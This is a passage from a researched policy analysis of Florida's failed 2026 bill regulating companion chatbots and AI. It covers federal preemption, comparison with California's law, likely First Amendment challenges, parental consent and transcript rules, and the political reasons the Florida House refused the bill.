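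These votes partly vindicate Perez. Members of both parties in Washington took the problem seriously, and a Senate committee endorsed the same basic idea as Florida's bill within about three months of his prediction. But a committee vote creates no legal protections, and the two chambers disagreed. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. They wanted online platforms to have a legal duty of care to prevent harm to children, which the House package left out.

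The proposals to limit state law moved more slowly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The three-year preemption would have applied to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Florida's rules on accounts, schools and contracts deal with how companies sell AI and how people use it, so the draft would probably not have preempted them.

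The Senate draft was a bigger threat to state laws. In September, negotiators were discussing a bill that would override them and give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill was competing with dozens of other AI bills in the two chambers, Bullis (2026) reported the same day in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

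Ten days later, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI "immediately", according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their appeal supports Perez's view that AI needs federal rules, but they were still asking for those rules five months after he told Floridians to expect them.

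The Justice Department expanded its work on AI in November by creating a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving the technology, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The task force can help prosecutors enforce existing laws, but it cannot create a parental consent rule.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any pending bill that has not passed by then expires. Democrats won control of Congress in November and can introduce their own versions in the next session. Perez gave no date for his prediction in April, so nobody can say exactly when it failed. But the Florida bill would have taken effect on 1 July, and by early December Florida families had gone five months without either the state law or a federal one.

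### Would Florida's rules have conflicted with other states' rules?

Fifty different state laws can contradict each other, so that a company cannot obey them all, or they can be compatible but expensive to follow. California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law in force since 1 January 2026, is a useful test because it covers many of the same subjects as Florida's bill. The table compares SB 243 as enacted with the final Florida bill.

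| Subject | California's SB 243 | Florida's bill | How a company could follow both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Can meet social needs, with human-like features and a lasting relationship as examples | Must have three specific abilities | Apply each state's rules to the products it covers |
| Parental consent | Not required | Required for every user under 18 | Ask for consent in Florida |
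| Reminders to minors | At least every three hours | At least hourly | Remind minors every hour |
| Talk of suicide | Protocol that includes referral to crisis services | Alert to the parent | Do both |
| Private lawsuits | Injured users can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Minors can claim up to $10,000 | No conflict |

None of these rules contradict each other. In a conversation of just over three hours, California requires a company to show a minor one reminder to take a break, after the third hour. Florida would have required four, one at the start and one after each hour. A company could comply with both laws by showing the Florida reminders to minors in both states.

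Following both laws would still cost more than following one. For Florida, the company would need a consent system, an alert system and a way to give parents transcripts, and for California it would need a crisis protocol. It would also need lawyers to work out which products each law covered. A chatbot that remembered its users and acted as a friend but never asked an unprompted emotional question might have counted as a companion chatbot in California but not in Florida.

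Florida's senators created that difference in February, when they narrowed Leek's original definition, which had closely followed California's. The change helped companies by removing some products from the bill, but it left them with two definitions to apply. Industry groups often ask states for narrower rules and also complain that state rules differ, but when one state narrows its rules, the differences between states can grow.

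The same thing has happened elsewhere. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that as states drafted chatbot laws in 2026, technology companies tried to shape the wording to exempt some of their main products. If companies win different exemptions in different states, they help create the patchwork they object to.

Tom Mann of the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in January that Florida's bill would create a "standalone state framework" with more compliance work and no clear safety benefit, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). He was right about the extra work, but the consent rule, transcripts and alerts that would have created it would also have given parents something California's law does not.

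By June other states were moving ahead with protections for minors because Congress had not acted, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). National companies therefore had to prepare for several state laws whatever Florida did. The Florida House's refusal spared them one more set of rules but could not create a single national standard.

### What the federal government challenged

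The threat of a federal lawsuit became more credible just before the special session. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump had named in his order. On 24 April, the day Brodeur filed SB 2-D, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appeared to be the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law since the order.

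The House refused Florida's bill four days later, so Perez could reasonably have taken notice. But the two measures have little in common. Colorado's law dealt with AI that might lead to decisions disfavoring certain groups, and the Justice Department argued that it violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by compelling discrimination. That argument does not obviously apply to a rule about parental consent. The Justice Department did not immediately tell reporters whether the case had come out of the Commerce Department's review, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

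Colorado had already repealed its law when the administration made a further proposal in July aimed at state AI laws it considered ideological, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In both cases, the administration mainly objected to states influencing what AI systems produce on matters such as race and sex, which is very different from requiring parental consent.

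A case in Minnesota is more worrying for supporters of the Florida bill. In August the Justice Department backed xAI in its lawsuit against the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to create fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party to the case. Minnesota's ban is not only about children, but they are among the people such images can harm. The administration was evidently willing to oppose such a state law despite its promises on child safety.

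The federal government does not appear to have challenged any state's companion chatbot law by early December 2026, eleven months after California's took effect. Florida could still have been sued, particularly over the parts of its bill that applied to adults. But if the Justice Department had sued and won, the worst result for those rules would have been that Florida could not enforce them. By declining to pass the bill, the House left Florida with no such rules to enforce from the start, though it spared the state the legal costs and the risk to its federal grants.

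## Objections to the bill itself

Some critics objected to the bill's provisions, apart from the question of whether states should regulate AI. Technology groups said it was too broad and threatened free speech. Grall, the only senator to vote against it in April, said it did not protect families enough.

### Was it too broad?

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a Washington advocacy group that favors low taxes and light regulation, criticized the bill two days after it died. The group's *Profile in Courage* (2026) praises Perez for stopping the bill and calls its definition of AI "bizarrely broad". The group wrote that the bill's requirements could have applied even to weather apps.

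The group quoted the definition accurately. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and a program that predicts rain does that. The wording is hardly bizarre, though, since Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Meeting the definition also triggers no duty by itself. Under the Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), the engrossed text, a weather app would have been in this position:

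- The rules on minors' accounts would not have applied, because the app does not ask emotional questions or keep up a personal dialogue.
- The bot notice probably would not have applied to an app that only displays forecasts, because the notice concerns "dialogue with a human counterpart". An app with a chat window would have needed it.
- The data rule probably would have applied, because it covers any company that "implements" AI.
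- A company selling the app to a state agency would have had to swear that it was not tied to China or another listed country.

The claim about weather apps is partly right, mainly because of the data rule, which the group did not mention. That rule would have most affected apps that sell or share information about their users.

Some of the group's other claims are weaker. It called the rights to supervise children's AI use and to know when one is talking to a machine "vague" and treated them as if they imposed duties, but the list of rights created no new duties. It also said the criteria for government contracts were poorly defined, but they are fairly ordinary legal tests based on who owns or controls a company, where it is organized and where it has its main office.

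The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group with an interest in the outcome, made a more careful case. Its members and those of NetChoice include Meta, Google and Snap, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. In a letter to senators on 9 January, CCIA (2026) acknowledged that regulation of digital services could have a significant impact on its members.

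CCIA argued in its letter that the definitions would cover customer service chats, workplace software, educational platforms and accessibility tools, and wrongly claimed that the bill treated them all as equivalent. Even Leek's original version had separate rules for companion chatbots, bots and AI companies, and an AI task force of the Florida Bar Business Law Section (2026) summarized the bill under those three headings that month. But CCIA had reason to worry about the bot notice and the data rule, which applied to far more than companion chatbots.

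Leek's defense on this point was also incomplete. He told senators that companion chatbots were not the bots people meet when they ask "a routine question on a website", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). That fairly described the consent rule, but his bill also regulated the routine bots.

In February, senators gave CCIA some of what it wanted by adding a cure period, much as the group had asked, and narrowing the rules on chatbots and bots. CCIA's position barely moved. On 27 April, CCIA (2026) again complained of "vague and expansive definitions of AI" and did not mention the changes.

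CCIA also objected to the bill's liability standard, calling "knowing or reckless" undefined and highly subjective. The bill doesn't define either term, but courts have long experience with both, and the standard protects companies that make honest mistakes.

The other complaint is stronger. CCIA feared that companies making general-purpose tools would be liable when customers used them to copy someone's likeness. It asked for an actual-knowledge standard and a procedure for removing material after a complaint, and senators added neither. The ban applies to whoever publishes or displays the likeness commercially, so the most obvious defendant is an advertiser who fakes a celebrity endorsement. A website that carries the ad may be more exposed than a toolmaker. An existing Florida law largely shields broadcasters, newspapers and magazines that run such an ad unknowingly, but the bill repeated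 that law without extending it to websites.

The objection that the bill is too broad is therefore strong against the data rule, moderate against the bot notices and weak against the rules on children. Senators could have answered most of it by limiting the data rule to larger companies, as Florida's 2023 privacy law does.

### Grall's dissent

Grall, by contrast, told the Senate on 28 April that the bill "weakens protections for parents" and that lawmakers had "lulled parents into believing" their children were safe, WGCU reported. She also called it "despicable" that advertising for the bill, which DeSantis had shared that morning, portrayed its opponents as sympathizers of Jeffrey Epstein.

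She objected mainly to the section on schools, and on 25 February she filed an amendment proposing an alternative (Florida Senate, 2026). The amendment failed on 4 March, when senators adopted a compromise from Leek.

| Subject | Grall's amendment | Text the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before grade 6 | No AI teaching tools | None, except under staff supervision or for English learners and students with disabilities |
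| Grade 6 and above | Only if a parent authorizes it | Allowed unless a parent opts out |
| Private prekindergarten providers in the state program | Not covered | Covered |
| Parent's access to the student's account | Read-only access, or information on request | Same |

Russon reported that Grall feared busy parents would overlook a notice and schools would then take their silence as permission. Leek also expected parents to overlook notices, but feared that students with disabilities or limited English would lose help as a result. Grall thought it worse for a child to use AI without a parent's knowledge than to lose that help, and Leek thought the opposite.

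Leek's worry was a good reply to Grall's version of the ban before grade 6, which had no exceptions, but a weaker reply to her rule for older students. The Senate could have generally required permission and exempted the two groups he was worried about, as his own text did for younger children. He had also already accepted her principle for companion chatbot platforms, which needed a parent's permission before opening an account. One could defend the difference by pointing out that a school chooses and supervises its tools, but under either opt-out or opt-in, a parent learns little about how a tool handles a child's data, which was one of Grall's concerns.

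Her second criticism went beyond schools. Costeines quotes her as saying that a law does "more harm than good" when its words "do not match up with actual rights", because people believe that lawmakers have acted. The bill's text supports her criticism, since its list of twelve rights created no rights and its school rules carried no penalty.

It is harder to show that the bill would have weakened anything parents already had. The school section preserved their existing rights to see education records, and the chatbot section preserved other legal remedies. Her claim is stronger as a warning that the bill would falsely reassure parents, though that does not apply to the whole bill. Parents would have benefited, for example, from an alert that their child had talked of suicide. The bill died, so neither her version of the school rules nor Leek's became law.

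### The social media law it copied

The chatbot bill borrows heavily from HB 3, Florida's 2024 social media law. Its definition of an account holder is nearly word for word the one in the Florida Senate's *Social media use for minors* (2024), the codified version of HB 3. The court fight over HB 3 is therefore the best guide to how the chatbot rules would have fared.

The two measures differ in ways that matter to a judge. The summary of HB 3's terms below comes from *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), an early ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

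| Subject | HB 3 | Chatbot bill |
|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | No account | Account with a parent's consent |
| Ages 14 and 15 | Account with a parent's consent | Same |
| Ages 16 and 17 | No restriction | Account with a parent's consent |
| Heavy use by children | At least 10% of daily users under 16 average two hours or more a day | No test |
| Design | Algorithms that select content, plus a feature such as infinite scrolling or autoplay | Memory, unprompted emotional questions and a continuing personal dialogue |
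| Exemptions that depend on subject matter | None | Chatbots in games and theme parks, if they avoid topics such as mental health |

CCIA and NetChoice sued over HB 3 in 2024. Judge Mark Walker blocked the contested parts in June 2025, but in November an appeals court panel voted 2–1 to let Florida enforce them during the appeal (Calvert, 2026, *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*). That was still the appeals court's most recent ruling on HB 3 when the House turned down the chatbot bill the following spring.

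Florida won more clearly on 14 October 2026, when three judges unanimously overturned Walker's injunction, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). The case now goes back to the federal court in Tallahassee, and the judges found only that the law would probably survive a full challenge, according to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). NetChoice said it was considering its options.

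### Would the chatbot rules survive the same test?

The appeals court first asks whether a law affects speech at all, then whether the law depends on what the speech says, and then how strictly to review it. A law that singles out topics or messages faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A law that applies regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

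Florida argued in 2025 that HB 3 only limited whom a company could sign contracts with. But the Eleventh Circuit held that the law probably does affect speech, because it determines who may speak and listen on certain platforms. The chatbot bill also describes a minor's account as a contract, but that label would probably not have spared the bill from First Amendment review.

HB 3 did well at the second step because it does not refer to content. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in October that Truth Social was "just as likely as Instagram" to be affected. The chatbot bill is more vulnerable because a system counts as a companion chatbot only if it asks "emotion-based questions", which a challenger could describe as a test of what the chatbot says. The exclusion for video games is worse for the state because it depends on topic. If two chatbots in the same game had identical memories and features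 but only one discussed mental health, that one would lose the exclusion.

Florida would have had a reasonable defense of the main definition. The 2025 ruling treated social media as a form of expression that can deal with any subject, and the state could have described companionship the same way, since a chatbot can ask how someone feels about football or a funeral. That defense would not have covered the video game exclusion, though a court might have struck out the exclusion and kept the rest.

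The state's reasons for the bill would also have mattered, because under the test the court applied, a law can be content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says. In defending HB 3, Florida pointed to features such as autoplay that keep children on a platform too long. Leek introduced the chatbot bill by quoting a chatbot's words to a suicidal boy. That was a powerful argument on the Senate floor, but in court the state would have been safer citing chatbots' memory, constant availability and product design.

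The chatbot bill would have reached further than HB 3, which would matter even under intermediate scrutiny. The appeals court stressed in October that HB 3 covers only social media platforms that "induce heavy use by children" and that use both algorithms and addictive features. The chatbot bill had no such limits, so it would have covered even a small service that few children used for more than five minutes. It would also have required parental consent for 17-year-olds. But it would not have banned anyone outright, whereas HB 3 bars children under 14 from covered platforms even with parental consent.

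Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote in a November 2025 dissent that HB 3 "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" online, MediaPost reported. That objection is weaker against the chatbot bill, because a teenager without a companion chatbot can still address the public and mainly loses the chance to hear the chatbot's replies. CCIA relied on this interest in receiving speech when it told senators that teenagers have a constitutional right to access information.

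The day after the HB 3 decision, the same court also ruled for Georgia, whose law requires social media platforms to check every user's age and get a parent's consent for those under 16. NetChoice had challenged the whole law without showing the full range of services it covered, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The judges did not declare the law constitutional, but their ruling would have made it difficult for a trade group to get Florida's chatbot rules struck down in one suit, because the group would have had to account for everything from romantic companion apps to general assistants. An individual company could still have challenged the rules as they applied to its own product.

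Requiring companies to display the bot notice raises a separate issue, compelled speech, which Martinez listed among the bill's unresolved legal questions. Courts are usually more lenient when a law requires a company to state a plain fact about its product, and "this is not a human" is such a fact. Requiring companies to repeat it to adults every hour would have been harder to defend than requiring them to state it once.

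On this evidence, the consent rule had a better than even chance of surviving a challenge in Florida's federal courts. The video game exclusion was its weakest point. The free speech objection was a good reason to redraft parts of the bill in April, but by October it was a much weaker reason to reject the consent rule.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

If a chatbot's output is not protected speech, much of the constitutional objection disappears. Conway declined to treat it as speech in the Setzer case in 2025, but only "at this stage", and the case settled before she had to decide. A widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting has since argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

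In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026), who works at the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide which answers an AI may give. That danger is real, but it is greatest when a law tells a chatbot what to say, whereas Florida's consent rule concerned who could open an account.

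In August 2026, a federal judge in San Jose came closer to the state's side by refusing to block a California law on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's reasoning that a personalized feed for a minor is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not protected speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the ruling protects a platform's choice to remove speech but not its choice to recommend it.

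Florida could have borrowed the comparison, since a companion chatbot also adapts to its user, but the argument would have been weak. A chatbot produces new sentences, which look much more like speech than a feed's arrangement of other people's posts does. The California decision would not have bound a Florida court anyway.

Florida could have defended the consent rule without arguing that chatbot output isn't speech, by using the appeals court's reasoning about HB 3. The court assumed that HB 3 burdened protected speech and still thought it likely to survive. Whether chatbot output is speech would have mattered more for the duty to keep chatbots from producing sexual material, which, unlike the consent rule, regulates the content of that output.

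### Age checks without a method

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance warned that the consent rule "all but ensures a show-your-papers system", in which users would have to hand over government identification or biometric data. NetChoice makes a similar complaint about HB 3 and adds that storing children's personal information attracts hackers and predators.

The chatbot bill did not require identification, and a company that asked for birth dates and heeded obvious warning signs had a decent defense. The group also said the bill's many notices encouraged companies to collect data, which makes little sense because a platform needs only a clock to show every user the same message.

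Still, with large penalties and no approved method for checking age, a cautious company might well have demanded identification. It would also have had to make sure that the adult giving consent was the child's parent, which can be more intrusive than checking an age. This would have affected adults too, because a platform can't identify minors without learning something about everyone else. In its 2025 ruling on HB 3, the appeals court agreed that the law burdened adults' speech as well as children's but still let Florida enforce it.

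Senators could have reduced the problem by copying the privacy safeguards in Florida's law on pornography sites.

CCIA predicted that companies would simply ban minors altogether. This was plausible, since Character.AI had already banned them from open-ended chats. Some parents would have welcomed a ban, but a teenager who used a chatbot to practice Spanish or write stories would have lost access even if her parents approved of her using it.

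### Do reminders and consent work?

*Florida Senate Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Unlikely* (Costeines, 2026) quotes at length Leek's statement in support of parental consent and regular reminders. Leek cited no study of either measure in that statement, and neither did CCIA in its letter doubting that the bill would improve safety. Both sides were arguing from intuition about how teenagers and parents behave.

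The case for reminders is clearest when users mistakenly believe they are talking to a person, as Leek worried companion chatbots lead children and vulnerable adults to do. A notice corrects that belief, and it would also contradict a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed therapist, as Garcia said one did to her son.

Many users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to a program. A lonely teenager can be attached to a chatbot despite knowing this, and an hourly reminder that it isn't human gives her no new information. The reminder might prompt her to stop. She might also dismiss it without reading, as people do with cookie banners, or find it painful to hear again that her only confidant is not real. This last possibility matters most for users already in distress, and the bill offered them no other source of help alongside the reminder.

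How often a user saw the notice would have depended on how they divided their time in the app, as well as on the total. A user who talked for 50 minutes without a pause would have seen it once, at the start, while one who opened the app for five minutes ten times a day might have seen it ten times if the platform treated each visit as a new interaction.

A platform could test the hourly notice fairly easily by showing it to a random half of a group of adult volunteers, then comparing how long each half stayed, how lonely they felt and whether they sought help elsewhere. The bill did not require companies to run such a test or report results, so Florida could have enforced the rule for years without learning whether it helped.

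Another objection is that minors might not have obeyed the consent rule. A child could have entered a false birth date, asked an older friend to pose as a parent, or moved to a service that ignored Florida law. Some parents would have consented without looking closely, as Grall and Leek both assumed some do with school forms. Under the consent rule, however, a child who gave her real age could not have used the service if her parent did nothing.

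HB 3 is the obvious source of evidence, but it provides little so far. In April 2025 Uthmeier sued Snap, accusing it of opening accounts for children aged 13 and younger after the law took effect. If he is right, the ban did not keep those children off the platform. But the allegation concerns only one company, and comparing the periods before and after the law is difficult because Walker's injunction stopped enforcement for much of 2025.

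A consent rule can still be worthwhile even if it stops only some children. It gives attentive parents a chance to intervene, and it gives the state a case against a platform that knows a user is a child and ignores it. The rule would have helped least when parents were absent or children were good at hiding what they did, and those children may be the most likely to depend on a chatbot.

### Reading a child's conversations

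The bill's most intrusive rule would have given a consenting parent copies of everything a child had written to the chatbot. CCIA objected to "parental access to all interactions" and to constant monitoring. A 17-year-old may ask a chatbot about her sexuality, a pregnancy or violence at home because she can't ask her parents. If she knows they can read the chat, she may not ask anyone. If one of them is violent, the transcript could put her in danger.

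The Florida Senate had considered a similar measure before. *An act relating to social media use by minors* (2025) would have required social media platforms to let parents view all of a child's messages. Giving parents access to chatbot transcripts is less intrusive in that it doesn't expose other children's messages, but it may intrude more on the child, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend.

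Supporters could answer with Garcia's experience of being unable to read her son's last messages. They could also point out that the alerts covered only talk of harming oneself or others, so a chatbot could have drawn a 13-year-old into sexual roleplay for months without triggering one. Even for self-harm, an alert depends on the company's software recognizing what the child means, and a parent reading the transcript could catch what the software missed.

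This argument for parental access is good when the child is 13 but much weaker when the child is 17. For older teenagers, the Senate could have given parents alerts and time limits, and allowed them to see full transcripts only after an alert or with the teenager's agreement.

The bill left teenagers one way to protect their privacy, probably by accident. Platforms would have had to delete a teenager's data when she closed her account, so she could have erased her conversations by closing it before her parents asked for copies. Teenagers whose parents most needed to see the conversations could have done the same, and the deletion might also have destroyed evidence for a later lawsuit.

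## Why the House refused

The House could have amended the parts of the bill that critics disliked, but it never gave either version a hearing. Perez said regulating AI was the federal government's job. DeSantis and reporters pointed to other possible causes: pressure from the White House, money from the AI industry, and the Speaker's long feud with the governor. These explanations can overlap, since a politician can sincerely hold a view, hear it from the president's staff as well, and not mind that it frustrates a rival.

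### How early Perez took his position

Perez was wary of state AI laws well before the first reported lobbying over this bill. On 18 November 2025, about two weeks before DeSantis announced his proposal, Perez sent House subcommittee leaders a memo setting aside a week in December for hearings on AI. He acknowledged that AI could harm "emotionally vulnerable users" but warned that, as with social media, "short-term legislative choices can have serious long-term consequences", according to WFSU's *The Florida House will take a deep dive into artificial intelligence* (2025).

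Those remarks supported caution, not federal control. The argument for federal control became prominent in December, after Trump entered the dispute. On 8 December, as the House began its week of hearings, he announced that he would sign an order against state AI rules. Florida Phoenix's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025) reported that the House had scheduled 14 hearings to discuss AI but not to set policy, which members believed the federal government should do. That month Perez said that national technology policy "is not something that states should be getting involved in" and that the House "stands with the president", according to News Service of Florida's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation*.

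This timing makes it hard to separate a belief about federal power from loyalty to Trump. Perez gave the president's view as one of his reasons, so he might have taken a different position under a president who wanted states to act. He also gave a reason that did not depend on Trump, telling reporters in February that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech".

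House leaders acted on the position early. In January they sent HB 1395 to four panels, which the News Service of Florida described as a traditional sign that leaders oppose a proposal. But the refusal was not yet final in the third week of February, when Perez said, "I wouldn't say it's a never," according to ClickOrlando's *‘Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights’ frozen in Florida House* (2026). His remark suggests that he did not object on principle to every state AI law, although a Speaker may also avoid a flat no while he is bargaining with the Senate over other bills.

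The House's votes on other AI bills only partly fit Perez's stated principle. In April 2025, while he was Speaker, the Legislature passed a bill to study AI's effects on Florida workers, with one dissenting vote. The study was consistent with wanting to learn before legislating, but DeSantis vetoed the bill.

The House's passage of HB 527 is harder to explain. The bill would have stopped insurers from denying or reducing a claim solely because of an AI system's output, according to the *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026) by AIF, a business lobby. DeSantis had proposed almost the same rule in December. The House passed the bill on 5 March despite AIF's opposition, the day after the Senate passed SB 482. HB 527 died in a Senate committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

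The House voted to regulate one use of AI in the same week that its Speaker said the federal government should "take care of AI". Perez could reasonably have defended HB 527 as a bill more about how insurers decide claims than about the technology, since states have always regulated insurance. A similar defense applies to the chatbot bill, because states have always protected minors too, and the bill's central rule was about when a child needs a parent's permission.

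### Contacts from the White House

In February 2026 White House staff contacted Perez and his aides about opposing the bill, according to unnamed sources in *White House Takes Stand Against DeSantis AI Bill* (2026), from the conservative news site The Daily Signal. An unnamed source in NBC News' *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million* said that David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, and Taylor Budowich, a former Trump official who had become an outside adviser, had told Florida officials they opposed DeSantis's plan.

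The White House neither confirmed nor expressly denied that anyone had called Perez. An official told The Daily Signal that the administration supported AI regulation that protects minors and that "any reporting otherwise is fatally flawed". Perez's communications director, Amelia Angleton, said he believed states should not interfere with Trump's ability to lead on the issue.

The same article quotes a source close to House leadership who said Perez had opposed the bill before he heard from the White House. That source had an interest in making the Speaker look independent, but the December statements and the January committee referrals support the claim.

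There is better evidence of White House lobbying in three other Republican-led states, where officials wrote a memo or legislators described the contacts on the record:

- **Utah.** A memo dated 12 February, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls a Republican's bill "unfixable". The bill would have made the largest AI developers publish safety and child-protection plans. It died, and a supporter blamed the "mid-session attack memo", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).
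- **Tennessee.** On 7 April Senator Ken Yager told colleagues that the White House had phoned that morning about his bill and that he was deleting parts of it at the White House's suggestion.
- **Missouri.** Senator Joe Nicola said he phoned a White House official to defend his bill and heard that it was overly broad and its penalties "a bit steep". Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that two fellow Republicans had already stalled the bill because they feared losing almost $90 million in federal broadband money.

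White House officials also pushed for changes to a Nebraska senator's bill on AI risk, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Legislators narrowed that bill to chatbots.

In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to object to this kind of pressure. The White House told reporters in April that it was "eager to work with partners" who would help carry out its national framework.

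These cases make the Florida account believable, but they do not show that a call changed Perez's mind. He seems to have needed little persuading. On 4 March he said the White House and the House were "on the same page" about AI (Caputo, 2026, *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*).

The lobbying would also better explain a decision to narrow the bill than a refusal to take it up. In Tennessee, Yager responded to the White House by limiting his bill to chatbots, which were also the main subject of Florida's bill. The Florida House took a similar approach to data centers but never tried it with the AI Bill of Rights. Two days before the regular session was due to end, the House rewrote the Senate's data center bill in what Florida Politics called a "compromise" with the Trump administration, WLRN reported. The rewritten bill still made data centers pay for their own utilities. The Senate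 accepted it late in the session, and it became law, according to Kiowa County Press.

On 1 June, less than five weeks after the special session, Trump nominated Perez as ambassador to Brazil. Trump had other reasons to favor Perez, so the nomination was not necessarily a reward for stopping the bill. He had praised Perez's work as Speaker in 2025, and Perez had just helped pass a congressional map of the kind Trump wanted from Republican states, according to WLRN's *Trump nominates Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez as ambassador to Brazil* (2026).

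### The "Big Tech cartel" and the industry's money

DeSantis accused the House of serving technology companies. The Florida Phoenix reported that six days before the special session, he predicted voters would ask House members, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?" After Perez's announcement on 28 April, DeSantis wrote that voters had elected Republicans to protect freedom from "both the Big Tech cartel and the medical industrial complex" (quoted in Costeines, 2026, *'Political Shenanigans'*). In another post, he looked forward to seeing House members campaign as "Big Tech enthusiasts".

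Perez's public response was milder. He agreed with the aim of protecting children and said he was "confident" in the House's position, according to WGCU.

DeSantis cited no payment or promise in the posts. The money that reporters have traced comes from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that favors light regulation of AI. Its main donors in 2025 included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity, according to NOTUS. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by mid-April 2026.

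The group acted twice in Florida before the House's second refusal. In February it announced that it would spend $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor with Trump's endorsement. On 4 March, the day the Senate passed SB 482, it gave $3 million of that to American Mission Florida, a new committee that bought advertisements for Donalds. Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026) reports that the group did not answer a question about what had happened to the rest. In April, Caputo described a $5 million donation the previous month, which seems to confuse the pledge with the payment.

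On 23 April, five days before the special session opened, Leading the Future endorsed Perez. Its first list of state legislative endorsements also included Garrison, who was due to succeed him, and Representative Fiona McFarland, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026). Florida Politics reported that term limits barred Perez from seeking another House term, so it is unclear what office, if any, the group meant to help him win.

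The endorsement came four months after Perez said states should stay out of technology policy and seven weeks after he let the first bill die. This timing does not show that the endorsement influenced his decision, since interest groups commonly endorse politicians who already agree with them. The dates alone cannot rule out that Perez acted in the hope of future support, but showing that he did would require evidence of a promise or a private understanding.

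The money for Donalds is even weaker evidence. He sat in the US House and had no vote on the Florida bill, which the Florida House had already stalled when NBC News reported the pledge. By August, a rival group that favors stricter AI rules, Public First Action, had also spent more than $2 million promoting him, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026). Its backers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Both sides described Donalds as sympathetic, and a researcher at the ethics group Issue One said they were spending to gain access.

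The industry plainly wanted influence in Tallahassee, and endorsing both the sitting Speaker and the next one was a sensible way to seek it. But by November Garrison was calling the dangers of AI urgent, so the endorsement evidently did not determine his position.

### The feud

For most of DeSantis's first six years as governor, the House gave him nearly everything he asked for. That ended soon after Perez became Speaker in November 2024. In January 2025, Perez and Albritton, the Senate president, rejected DeSantis's call for a special session on immigration. The Legislature then passed a bill that put the state's agriculture commissioner, rather than the governor, in charge of immigration enforcement. DeSantis vetoed it, and the two sides settled on a board that included both officials. DeSantis said he had no hard feelings when he signed the compromise, according to Orlando Weekly.

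The peace had ended by April 2025, when Perez was publicly complaining of the governor's "temper tantrums" and "lies", according to the headline of Gancarski's *Bad blood* (2025). The House also overrode some of DeSantis's budget vetoes and investigated Hope Florida, a charity, according to Particle's *Trump Names Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez U.S. Ambassador to Brazil*. In 2026 the two men fought over property taxes and the budget as well as AI. FOX 13's *Florida AI legislation update* reported that Perez vowed the House would no longer be a "rubber stamp".

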